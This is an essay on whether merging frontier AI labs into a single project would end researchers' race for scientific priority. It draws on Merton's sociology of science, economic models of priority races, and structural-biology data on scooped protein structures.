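# Scientific ambition and the race for priority in frontier AI: would a single lab remove the drive?

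## Scientific credit and the case for a single frontier lab

In the sociology of science, priority means recognition as the first to make a discovery. Scientists compete for it because academic posts, research funds and prizes go largely to people who disclosed a new result first. Many of the researchers who build frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, trained in that culture and now work for rival companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some writers on AI policy want governments to replace the rivals with a single lab that builds all frontier AI, partly because competition pushes every developer to hurry. It is unclear whether researchers in that lab would still want to make the next breakthrough first.

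### Why scientists compete to be first

The standard account of priority comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who published it in 1957. Merton traced the disputes over who found something first, which recur throughout the history of science, to the institution of science. He argued that vanity could not explain why friends and bystanders with nothing to gain often took up these disputes on a discoverer's behalf. Science prizes originality very highly, but the only thing a discoverer owns is the recognition for the discovery. Once a chemist has published a reaction, for example, any other chemist may use it. A scientist who comes second gets almost no recognition, though the work may be equally good.

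Credit helps scientists earn a living. Hiring committees and funding panels cannot observe talent directly, so they look at published findings, and prize committees look for the person who made a discovery first. Sociologists call this arrangement the reward system of science. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science*, named after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more, used interviews with Nobel laureates to study how science distributes rewards and how that affects which ideas spread. A well-known scientist tends to get more credit than an unknown one for the same work, so the benefits of an early success compound.

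All this matters more because two or more people often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions made this way. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gave the usual explanation that the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate until the result is within reach, and by then many investigators have turned to the same problem. He had already gone further in 1961 with the hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), which would make discoveries with a single discoverer the exceptions that need explaining.

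A scientist therefore has good reason to fear being scooped, or beaten to publication by another team working on the same result. Teams are in a priority race when they know or suspect that they are pursuing the same result. Merton traced several bad habits to such races, including secrecy early in a project, bitter disputes and a stream of premature papers meant mainly to stake a claim. He regarded these habits as normal responses to a badly designed institution. Economists have since built formal models of priority races.

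Researchers want to be first both because making a discovery is rewarded and because a competitor might make it sooner. Merging the labs would remove the competitor and the deadline it sets, but the reward may stay the same.

### Would merging labs reduce racing?

The complaint that rivalry makes researchers hurry is much older than AI. In the late 1820s, followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon described men of science as "haunted by the work of a competitor" and forced to rush alone through work that needed deliberation and the help of others. Merton quotes them in a footnote.

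Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, applies similar reasoning to the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever work people can. A developer with competitors has an incentive to reach each new capability first, and this incentive may be strong enough to make the developer neglect safety. Competition also discourages pausing. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable between human-level and superintelligent AI, which is when a developer in a close race would least want one. At first sight, a single project would have no competitors to race.

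They then give reasons to expect a smaller effect:

- Teams inside the single project could race each other.
- Governments could restrain racing between several labs through regulation, so the alternative to a merger need not be the present free-for-all.
- Competition also does some good. Rivals examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible, and they build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference.

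Hadshar and Davidson estimate that a single project would mean less racing among Western developers, "but maybe not a lot less". They call the net effect on the race with China unclear. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and so ease the pressure, but China might centralize in response, and a project that politicians had founded to beat China would be hard to pause. Overall, they lean against centralizing because it would concentrate power, but they say they could easily be wrong.

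The first item on the list matters most for the question of credit, and they give it only a line. They treat the lab as the competitor, but in Merton's account the competitor is usually a person. Even if a merger left no outside company to scoop the lab, a colleague on another team could still scoop a researcher. Something similar has happened for years at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose two large detector teams, ATLAS and CMS, searched for the Higgs boson in parallel, each hoping to see it first.

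CERN is also the model for a proposal by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, whose *My recent lecture at Berkeley* argues for a "CERN for AI" that would pool the resources of many companies and countries. He argues that a project far ahead of everyone else could take its time over safety, because a small outfit that cut corners would still fail to catch up. The members would first build secure chips and data centers, then work on safety, and only then pool their efforts to make the systems more capable. He expects progress to accelerate at that last stage, since the project would combine computing power and trade secrets that competitors now keep apart. A joint lab could therefore involve less racing and still move faster, so a change in pace after a merger would by itself be weak evidence of anybody's motives.

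### What a joint project would look like

A single frontier lab run jointly by several governments, in place of competing developers, exists only on paper. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives an unusually specific design and includes a draft treaty. It models the project on Intelsat, through which the United States and its partners ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Members would forbid any training run above 10^27 floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used to train a model, unless the project approved it. MacAskill wants the project to have "at least a short-term monopoly" on developing AGI,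 chiefly so that it can slow down once AI begins to speed up AI research. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A monopoly would also make it easier to restrict dangerous uses and to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft. He worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and has grown more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it.

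The project would contract the development out to one or more companies rather than hire a new workforce, and the choice of company would need a two-thirds vote. The researchers would presumably be much the same people, in the same sort of teams as before. If the members chose two contractors, rivalry would continue inside the monopoly. Even with a single contractor, the labs would compete for the contract, and the obvious way to win it would be to be ahead at the time of the vote.

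### Three ways the drive could survive

If competition between companies mostly drives researchers, the staff of a joint project can be expected to slow down once that competition ends. If the wish for credit mostly drives them, there are three responses to look for.

Researchers inside the lab might push to advance capabilities. They could compete with other teams for computing time, ask for larger training runs and argue against pauses. This would undermine the main purpose of MacAskill's monopoly. A manager whose only worry was a rival firm loses little from a pause, but a researcher a few months from a career-making result loses more, particularly if someone on another team might finish it in the meantime.

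They might instead insist on publication. The leaders of a joint project could offer internal credit, which outsiders cannot see, but there is some reason to doubt that this would satisfy the best people. Merton held that outstanding scientists tend to be "cosmopolitans", who look to their peers across the country and abroad more than to the colleagues around them. He cited K. E. Clark's study of American psychologists, which asked whose opinion of their work they cared about. The especially productive ones were more likely than a comparison group to name leading psychologists elsewhere over people in their own workplace. The study covered one discipline in the 1950s and relied on self-reports. A merger of AI labs would also bring many of the peers whose opinion counts into the same workplace, which could make internal credit considerably more attractive.

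Security rules could undo that advantage. Brundage would at least try dividing the project's algorithmic secrets between teams, so that a leaker or defector could take only some of them. He admits that this would cause cultural problems and might go too far. A researcher behind such a partition might do the best work in the field without the next team knowing. The project could keep a secret, dated record of the discovery and promise to publish it later, but the researcher would have to trust the promise and be willing to wait. Brundage does not want the project to be overly secretive, and he would have it publish some scientific results along the way.

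Researchers' remaining option is to leave. MacAskill concedes that the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project. He expects an international one to recruit them more easily and get them to accept arduous security measures, though he offers no evidence. His treaty restricts training runs but not where researchers may work. Someone who resigned could join a project in a country outside the agreement, join what Brundage calls a rogue project, or move to another branch of science where publishing is still normal. A researcher who moves to protein chemistry deprives the joint project of some talent, while one who joins an outside AI effort may also help restart the race that the merger ended.

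### Motives that look like ambition for credit

None of this behavior proves that a researcher wants credit. At least four other motives can produce it, and most people will have several at once.

Money is the most obvious motive. An engineer who holds company shares gains when the company pulls ahead, and may leave when another employer offers more. A merger could remove that incentive or keep it, depending on how the contractor pays its staff. The useful evidence comes from cases where money and scientific credit conflict, such as a scientist who takes a lower salary for the right to publish.

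Curiosity is harder to separate out. Merton reports a survey in which eminent "starred" American scientists named personal curiosity most often as the spur to their work, and rivalry next. A purely curious researcher wants to know the answer and does not much mind who gets credit for it. Such a person might be happy in a secret lab with the world's largest computers, and would push for bigger experiments there even without a rival.

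The ranking in that survey calls for some caution because scientists have a motive to understate rivalry. Merton observed that their profession values humility as well as originality, so they want recognition but are embarrassed to be seen wanting it. He and his colleague Elinor Barber counted more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, including a dream about it, although Freud's biographer Ernest Jones wrote that he was never interested in the subject. The surgeon William Halsted was also reputed to be indifferent to priority, yet he claimed in a letter to have anticipated another man's work on cocaine anesthesia by five or six years. Merton picked these examples to make a point, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. They are still reason enough not to take a scientist's denial of ambition at face value, and the same goes for what AI researchers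 say about themselves.

Belief in AI's benefits is a different motive. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases wants it soon, because more people die with every month of delay. That person could oppose a pause as stubbornly as someone who wants scientific credit. But if another team were better placed to finish the work, the believer should be willing to hand over the results and help, while a researcher who wanted the credit would be tempted to hold them back.

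The last motive is the belief that someone else will build it anyway, so restraint achieves nothing. Merton's work on multiple discovery seems to support this belief, but he qualified it. Nobody knows how many competent people must work on a problem before its solution becomes likely within a given time. If funders keep reducing the number working on it, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He meant this as a warning to agencies that were cutting what they saw as wasteful duplication. A joint project with a ban on outside training runs would aim for this same effect. The belief that someone else will build it should weaken as the ban takes hold, but persist for as long as China or another capable country stays outside. Ambition for credit does not depend on outsiders in this way, so researchers who kept pressing for speed after the last serious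 competitor had gone would need a reason other than competition with outsiders.

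## Economic models of competition for priority

Merton explained why scientists want to be first. Economists asked why the people who pay for research would reward it so unevenly, and concluded that rewarding priority solves a problem faced by anyone who employs researchers. A joint project would face that problem too, though it might have other ways to deal with it.

### Paying for work that nobody can watch

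A funder cannot easily tell whether a chemist spent a year thinking hard about a reaction or sat idle, because both may end without a result. Paying by the hour would reward people for looking busy. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, treat priority as a solution to this problem. The reward goes to whoever discloses a result first, because everyone can observe that, whereas nobody can observe effort. Paying the runner-up as well would create another problem, since a person who publishes a month later may have worked independently or may have copied.

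Priority also encourages scientists to share their findings. Since anyone may use a published finding, its discoverer has little chance to sell it and some reason to keep it quiet. But a scientist who wants credit for a finding has to make it public. Stephan and Levin (1996) list priority, money and the love of puzzles as the traditional incentives in science, and they credit priority with getting scientists to share information quickly. Stephan's survey of the field, *The Economics of Science* (1996), likewise stresses that the reward structure encourages people to produce knowledge and share it.

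In an earlier paper, *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), Dasgupta and David distinguished scientists from technologists by how they treat disclosure. Scientists add to a public stock of knowledge, while technologists work for the profits that private owners draw from discoveries. AI companies hire scientists to work under the rules of technology. A secretive joint project would be an odd mixture of public funding, as in science, and closed results, as in technology.

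The argument from unseen effort applies only partly to a single lab. A research manager can judge effort better than a distant funder by looking at code, experiment logs and computer time. But deciding whether a failed line of research was a sensible attempt still takes expertise, and a breakthrough is still the easiest thing to promote somebody for. The managers of a joint project would therefore probably keep rewarding people for making discoveries first.

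### Spreading scientists across rival methods

Philosophers of science have added another argument for priority, about who works on what. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models, and all agree that crystallography gives an individual the better chance of success. If each chemist picks the better method, they all choose crystallography, and they will never find the structure if only model-building can reveal it.

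Kitcher then supposes that the discoverer wins a coveted prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. Crowding now makes the better method less attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 chemists can choose between crystallography, which has a 60 percent chance of working, and model-building, which has a 30 percent chance. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both work. With all 90 on crystallography, each has a 1 in 150 chance of the prize, so a chemist who would have a better chance as the only model-builder will switch. If a couple of dozen people are enough to give either method nearly its full chance, the switching stops at about 60 crystallographers and 30 model-builders, when everyone's chance is 1 in 100. The community's chance of an answer has risen from 60 percent to almost 90 percent, though no chemist was trying to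 raise it.

Kitcher points out limits to this result. Some methods need a critical mass of workers before they have any real prospect of success. A chemist gains nothing by switching to such a method alone, so in a large community the prize-seekers end up as bunched together as the truth-seekers. Kitcher's remedy is a lab director who can move a whole group at once.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why the rule exists. The rule rewards only the first success, not effort or talent, so scientists weigh a program's chance of success against the credit they can expect from joining it. As a result, more of them choose the promising programs, but some choose the others. Strevens argues that this allocation works especially well when later successes add little benefit to society. That condition often fails in AI safety. If one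 team reports that a safety technique works, independent confirmation by a second team is valuable, but the priority rule gives that team very little credit.

Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that Strevens treats the scientific community as if it awarded prestige in a single act. Individual scientists give credit to whoever they believe came first, which is often whoever they happened to hear of. For example, Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighborhoods segregate, but James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal, based on a dissertation he had written twenty years before. In Rubin and Schneider's own model, credit tends to go to well-connected people, and scientists can move away from the best allocation of effort. Security partitions inside a joint project could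 misdirect credit in the same way.

Competition for priority spreads researchers across different methods, but a single lab would need this benefit less than any other that competition provides. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns scientists to methods directly, and the head of a joint project would come close to holding that post. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* makes the related point that institutions, as well as individual self-interest, can divide up research. It also warns that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, so training and recruitment need planning. A director might not, however, be willing to back an unfashionable method.

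Despite these benefits, critics have long complained that the priority rule wastes work and rewards haste. Several teams may pursue the same discovery when one would be enough, and because they rarely publish their dead ends, each may repeat the others' failures. Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after the first person to describe it rewarded "hasty and careless work". Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a population of competing scientists and found that rewards for priority led them to use smaller samples and produce less reliable results. The harm was smaller when each study cost more to set up, or when scientists who came second got a larger payoff.

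### How a scientist decides when to publish

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models the rival and the reward separately, which makes it especially useful for thinking about a merger. In the model, two identical scientists have the same idea at about the same time and work on it independently. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started. Investing more raises the chance of a successful start, with diminishing returns. In structural biology, where Hill and Stein tested the model, this investment is largely the time and money spent growing a protein crystal. A scientist who gets started then decides how long to let the project mature before publishing, and earns no credit until then.

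A project has a potential, P, which measures how important the question is. Both scientists can see the potential before they begin. The project's quality, Q, measures how well the scientist carried out the work, as a share of the best possible result. Quality rises with the time spent, m, but each further month adds less than the one before. The finished project is worth P × Q(m). The first to publish gets full credit for that value, and the other gets a fraction s of the credit for theirs. Many earlier models of races set s at zero, but Hill and Stein let the loser keep some credit.

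Neither scientist can see the other's progress. Each believes only that the other, if there is one, started within Δ years before or after they did.

Hill and Stein solve the model backward, so they begin with a scientist who has already started. If she has no rival, she weighs the gain from improving the work against the cost of waiting for the credit. She publishes when the work's proportional rate of improvement has fallen to her discount rate r, the yearly rate at which she marks down credit that comes later:

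Q′(m) / Q(m) = r

A possible rival adds a second term. Let g be the probability that the rival managed to start. In equilibrium both scientists publish when

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + g(1 − s) / (Δ[2 − g(1 − s)])

The added term is the risk of preemption, written as a yearly rate of loss. Working longer raises her chance of coming second by g/2Δ a year, and if she comes second she loses 1 − s of the credit. Dividing the expected loss by the share of credit she expects to receive gives a proportional loss, which she can compare with the proportional gain in quality. Since the right-hand side is now larger, she stops while the work is still improving quickly. The term grows if a rival is more likely, if the two probably started close together, or if the loser gets less credit. It is zero if there is no rival (g = 0) or if first and second place receive equal credit (s = 1).

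The project's potential, P, appears in neither equation. A scientist working alone has no more reason to rush an important project than a trivial one, because importance multiplies the credit for finishing now and for finishing later by the same amount. Potential affects timing through the decision to enter. Both scientists invest more to get into a promising project, so each is more likely to face a rival, and both publish sooner. The most promising projects are therefore the most rushed and end up with the lowest quality, a pattern Hill and Stein found in their data on protein structures.

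Hill and Stein also consider a planner who cares about the knowledge but not about who produces it. They show that this planner follows the same publication rule as a scientist with no rival, so all of the extra hurry in the model comes from caring who is first.

The same equations make the complaint about duplicated work more precise. A second scientist who starts the project adds to society's chance of an answer only if the first fails to start, which has probability 1 − g. But she can expect to win half of the races she enters, so even if losers get nothing, a successful start earns her on average 1 − g/2 of the full credit. The difference, g/2, is credit she would take from the other scientist without adding a discovery. Some of the extra entry this encourages may still be worthwhile if society gains much more from a discovery than the discoverer does.

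### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of anything in AI. Suppose a project's quality after m years is 1 − e^(−m), so a scientist reaches 63 percent of its potential after one year and 86 percent after two. Her discount rate is 0.1 a year. To keep the algebra short, the example replaces the rival's choices with a constant rate λ at which somebody else publishes the same result. At λ = 0.5, a rival publishes after two years on average, with a 39 percent chance of publishing within the first year.

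With no rival, her rule is 1/(e^m − 1) = 0.1. This gives m = ln(11), or about 2.40 years, and a quality of 0.909.

Now suppose a rival arrives at a rate of 0.5 and second place earns nothing. The 0.5 adds to her discount rate, so m = ln(1 + 1/0.6), or about 0.98 years, and quality drops to 0.625. She finishes 17 months sooner but loses almost a third of the project's quality. Rushing is sensible for her because taking the full 2.40 years would have given her a 70 percent chance of losing the race and reduced her expected credit, after discounting, from 0.35 of the project's potential to 0.22. Hill and Stein's equation gives the same added rate of 0.5 if a rival is certain to be in the race, the two start dates can differ by up to two years, and the loser gets nothing.

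Losers in real races usually get something. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein's companion paper on structural biology, reports that scooped teams receive 21 percent fewer citations. Suppose, then, that second place keeps 79 percent of the credit. Her rule becomes

Q′(m) / Q(m) = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.21e^(−0.5m) / (0.79 + 0.21e^(−0.5m))

Solving the equation numerically gives an m of about 2.08 years and a quality of 0.875.

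| Situation | Time spent (years) | Quality | Chance that a rival publishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.909 | 0% |
| λ = 0.5, loser gets nothing | 0.98 | 0.625 | 39% |
| λ = 0.5, loser keeps 79% | 2.08 | 0.875 | 65% |

The scientist in the last row expects to lose the race about two times in three, but she hardly hurries, because the loser still gets about 79 percent of the credit. For a result that the whole field is waiting for, the loser's share could be well below that. Scooped teams are also less likely to publish in top journals, and citations do not reflect a missed prize or a job that went to the winner.

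### The same scientist after a merger

Suppose this scientist's employer and all its competitors merged into one lab. That would remove the outside rivals who accounted for much of λ. How far λ fell would depend on who else could still reach the result first.

Researchers in a single lab would still have rivals. The obvious ones are their colleagues, at least if the lab lets two teams work on the same problem, but new entrants could also compete. *The simple economics of research portfolios* points out that knowing somebody has solved a problem is valuable because it shows that the problem can be solved. It cites a history of the transistor which estimates that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organizations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible. A joint project that announced a striking new capability would give every outsider the same sort of hint. The project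 would keep the credit if an outsider then repeated the result, but that outsider would be a more serious competitor for the next one.

Promotion contests can keep researchers under pressure to compete even when no two of them work on the same problem. If two researchers hope for the same senior post, each has a reason to produce something impressive before the decision. Economists call such contests tournaments, and use them to explain how a large prize for the winner can increase effort. *Incentives in Basic Research* (1997) analyzes how researchers respond when a funder replaces a few large awards with many small ones or changes the timing of an award, and briefly extends the analysis to firms. The managers of a joint project would also have to choose the number, size and timing of awards.

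They would also decide what the loser gets, which, judging by the worked example, could matter more than the number of rivals. Suppose the merger cuts λ from 0.5 to 0.2, but the lab gives all the internal credit to whichever team succeeds first. The scientist now spends about 1.47 years on the project and reaches a quality of 0.769. She rushes more than she did under open competition with a 79 percent share for second place, even though a rival is less than half as likely to appear in any given month. To restore her earlier patience, a winner-take-all lab would have to cut λ to about 0.04, or one preemption every 23 years. If the lab gave both teams equal credit, she would take the full 2.40 years however many colleagues were working on the same thing.

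Several journals have adopted "scoop protection" policies to soften the loss of being beaten to a result, according to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The brief also argues that government subsidies for collaborative research can reduce the temptation to cut corners. A single lab could go further and list everyone who worked on a problem as a joint discoverer. But people who will share the credit anyway may leave the hard work to others, which is the difficulty that Dasgupta and David started from.

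How much researchers can see of each other's progress also matters. In Hill and Stein's model, neither scientist can visibly pull ahead, which is part of why both compete so hard. In an open lab, a team that learned it was a year behind might drop the problem or join the leaders, though two teams that could see they were level might race harder. If the lab divided its secrets between teams, as Brundage would at least try to do, researchers would again have to guess whether another team was about to finish.

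In the model, a scientist invests more in starting a project when a rival is less likely, because she has a better chance of collecting the full credit. After a merger, she should therefore be keener to start promising projects and then take longer over each. An observer who saw only the longer wait for results could easily mistake it for a loss of drive.

Secrecy would affect her behavior differently. Suppose the lab published each discovery ten years after its completion. At a discount rate of 0.1, the delayed credit would be worth 37 percent as much to her as immediate credit. The embargo reduces the reward for finishing early and for finishing late by the same proportion, so it does not change her choice of m, but she will invest less in getting started. Unlike Hill and Stein's scientists, a real researcher facing that embargo might have several other employers to turn to.

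### Curiosity, impatience and harm

The scientists in Hill and Stein's model want only credit. Hill and Stein mention in a footnote the rival view that scientists work for the satisfaction of solving puzzles, but they leave this motive out of the model. A purely curious scientist as patient as the one in the example would take the same 2.40 years with or without rivals.

Curious people can also be impatient, as can people who expect AI to save lives. In the winner-take-all version of the example, only the sum of r and λ matters. A scientist with a discount rate of 0.6 and no rival stops at 0.98 years, as does one with a discount rate of 0.1 who faces a rival at λ = 0.5. An outsider who saw only how quickly they published could not tell which of them feared being scooped. A merger would reveal the difference, because removing the rival would slow only the second scientist. If researchers in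 a joint project kept hurrying after all competition had ended, including competition for promotion, impatience would be a better explanation than priority.

The model also covers only how long scientists work and leaves out how hard they work during that time. It treats each project separately, although the winner of one race often enters the next with more money and a better team. Merton's Matthew effect describes that advantage. In a frontier lab, the prize might be a larger share of computing power. A researcher who came second would then lose more than the credit for a single paper, and s would be lower than an estimate based on citation counts.

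The model's most serious omission for AI is harm to other people. Poor quality matters to the planner only because it makes the result less valuable. Another team can usually redo a hasty protein structure, but a hastily built AI system might injure people who had no part in the decision to release it. If, in the worked example, each unit of missing quality did as much damage to outsiders as a unit of quality did good, the best time to publish would rise from 2.40 years to ln(22), or about 3.09 years. A scientist with no rival would still publish at 2.40 years because the damage does not reduce her credit, and so would a scientist driven by curiosity who ignored the damage. Removing competition would take away one reason to hurry, but the lab would still need rules or reviewers to make its researchers wait the remaining eight months.

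## Measured effects of priority races in structural biology

To test a model of priority races, economists need to find teams that worked on the same problem at the same time, including those that gave up after another team published. They also need to measure the quality of each team's work separately from its importance. Few fields keep such records, but structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, keep them in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 150,000.

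### How the archive records a race

Most structural biologists use X-ray crystallography. They grow crystals of a protein, expose them to X-rays and fit a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. The target is a known protein and the method hardly varies, so two teams working on the same protein are doing nearly the same project. The archive groups proteins by the similarity of their chemical sequences, which makes these matching projects easy to find.

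The Protein Data Bank records when a team collected its X-ray data, when it deposited the finished structure and when the structure became public. Journals require a deposit before publication. The archive keeps the deposit confidential until the paper appears, or for a year if no paper does, so structures from abandoned projects also become public. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* counts a race when two teams deposited the same structure before either version became public. The team whose version was released second lost the race, and had therefore finished its work without seeing the winner's.

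In one such race, a team at Leiden University collected its data on an enzyme in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team did. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden team published a nearly identical structure in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, a much less prominent journal, and received 39.

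### What the losers lost

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects, and compared the winner and loser of each. This comparison would mislead if better labs usually won. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from a top-50 university (28 percent, against 22 percent of losers), but the two sides' structures were almost equal in quality, and adjusting for the teams' earlier records barely changed the results.

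Losing a race reduced the chance of publication by only 2.6 percentage points, from 88 percent among winners. It reduced the chance of appearing in a top-ten journal by 6 points, from 32 percent. Losers received 21 percent fewer citations than winners, which still gave them about 44 percent of the two sides' combined total.

Journal editors seem to account for most of the loss. When both papers were published in ranked journals, the loser received 16 percent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 percent after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Of the scooped papers that appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the competing structure came out. Losers who followed within a month had no fewer citations than winners, while those who followed about eight months later had around half as many. Some of these teams may have chosen to wait, so the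 delay may not explain the whole difference.

Reputation also affected how citations were divided, consistent with Merton's Matthew effect. A lab with a strong record that beat a weaker one received 65 percent of their combined citations, while a weaker lab that beat a stronger one received only 46 percent.

Losing a race also affected careers. Over the next five years, scooped scientists were about 6 percent less likely to publish another structure, and their other work received 20 percent fewer citations. The effects were largest for newcomers, who had published their first paper no more than seven years earlier. They were 12 percent less likely to publish anything in the life sciences, and citations to their later work fell by 34 percent, compared with 16 percent for veterans. The ten-year estimates were smaller and less certain. If careers in a joint project worked similarly, its junior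 researchers would have the strongest reason to fear a rival team.

### Fear of being scooped

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists what they expected to happen. They invited almost 9,000 by email, and 822 replied.

| | Biologists' average estimate | All races in the archive | Races most like the survey question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
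| Chance that a scooped project is published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The last column covers races in which one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser learned it had lost soon after depositing its structure. Even in these races, the biologists were far too pessimistic. Some of the gap may arise because scientists can feel scooped by a paper that overlaps with their project in ways the archive does not record. Only 9 percent of those invited replied, and people who worry about being scooped may have been more willing to reply.

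Scientists decide when to publish based on what they expect to happen, so they can rush if they overestimate how much credit they would lose by coming second. In the earlier worked example, lowering the loser's expected share of the credit from 79 percent to the 41 percent these biologists expected would cut the time spent from 2.08 years to about 1.45, and the quality from 0.875 to 0.77. Researchers could bring these fears to a joint project, and its managers might reduce some of the rushing by telling them how runners-up had actually fared.

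### Rushed work on important proteins

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using only facts known in advance, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Their quality score combined the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the model and data held back for checking, and the number of implausible bond angles. The archive calculates or checks these measures itself, so scientists cannot inflate the scores of their own structures.

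Hill and Stein then compared structures near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with structures near the bottom (the 10th). In university and industry labs, the high-potential structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of 6 percent. Scientists finished them two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Hill and Stein are more cautious about the speed result because the archive does not record the time spent growing crystals.

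Hill and Stein adjusted for molecular size in case important proteins are harder to solve, as larger molecules usually are. This reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same senior scientist, in case careless scientists choose fashionable proteins. Nearly three quarters of the difference in quality remained, but the difference in speed shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

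Drug designers need a sharp picture of the protein they are targeting, but about 35 percent of the structures from university and industry labs missed a commonly proposed threshold for sharpness. Other teams later deposited better versions, which closed about three quarters of the gap in quality that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again, at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work caused by racing has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They do not subtract the benefit of having a rough structure some months earlier.

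### Scientists with less reason to race

Structural-genomics groups had much less to gain from priority than other scientists in the archive. These publicly funded teams were set up to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins, including many that few people had studied, so that others could solve related ones more easily. The American groups belonged to the Protein Structure Initiative, which ran from 2000 to 2015. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), an article from Northwestern University's business school, Hill says these labs worked through lists of proteins "without being encouraged to write lots of papers".

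Hill and Stein compared 4,219 of these groups' structures with 16,215 from university and industry labs. The last two rows of the table, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates, show how promising structures differed from unpromising ones within each set.

| | University and industry labs | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Structures in a priority race | 8% | 3% |
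| Average time from X-ray data to deposit | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Time spent on promising structures | 2.5 months less | almost 2 months more |
| Quality of promising structures | 0.65 standard deviations lower | 0.26 standard deviations lower |

The structural-genomics scientists spent more time on important proteins than on others, while the other labs spent less. The quality of their structures still fell as a protein's potential rose, but by much less than in the other labs. This may be because they cared somewhat about priority, since they did publish a fifth of their structures, or because important proteins are harder in ways that size does not capture. In their preferred estimate, Hill and Stein attribute only the difference between the two groups, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition, and they regard this figure as conservative.

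Structural-genomics scientists had less interest in priority, yet they deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average than other researchers, mainly because they seldom waited to write a paper. Their groups around the world have contributed nearly 15,000 structures. Their proteins were somewhat simpler and their teams larger, so the comparison slightly favors them. It is still evidence that researchers keep producing results when they have little priority to win. A joint AI project could be just as productive if much of its work consisted of known tasks that managers could list. The structural-genomics record is less informative about work that depends on original ideas.

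### Could selection explain the difference?

Biologists did not join structural-genomics groups at random. Those who care little about credit are more likely to take a post that offers little, so the difference could reflect the people as much as the posts. Greater care alone probably does not explain it, because the two groups did work of similar quality on unpromising proteins. Differences in ambition would fit the data well, since ambitious scientists have the most reason to hurry when a protein is important. The comparison of projects under the same senior scientist cannot settle this because it covers only university and industry labs. Following scientists who moved from one kind of post to the other would be a better test.

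A merger would move people who had already chosen to compete into new jobs. If the job shapes behavior, many of them might come to act like the structural-genomics scientists. If ambitious people stay ambitious wherever they work, they would probably look for another way to get credit. The structural-genomics groups also had fewer rivals and less to gain from winning, whereas a merger might change only the number of rivals.

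Hill and Stein ran an experiment that comes closer to that situation. They asked scientists to imagine a project with promising early results and varied the information about competitors. Among 309 structural biologists, those told that another team was very probably doing similar work said they expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that this was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. Because the scientists were assigned to the versions at random, differences in personality cannot easily explain the result.

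They put the same questions to researchers in other fields, including immunology, condensed-matter physics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete replies in all. Scientists in every field planned to finish sooner when they expected a rival. The projects were imaginary, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part. Still, the experiment gives some reason to expect that ambitious researchers would take longer over their work if a merger left them without rivals.

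### How far the results apply to AI

The experiment did not include computer science. Hill and Stein would expect similar results in other fields where researchers agree in advance about which projects are promising, coming second carries a serious penalty, and extra time reliably improves the work.

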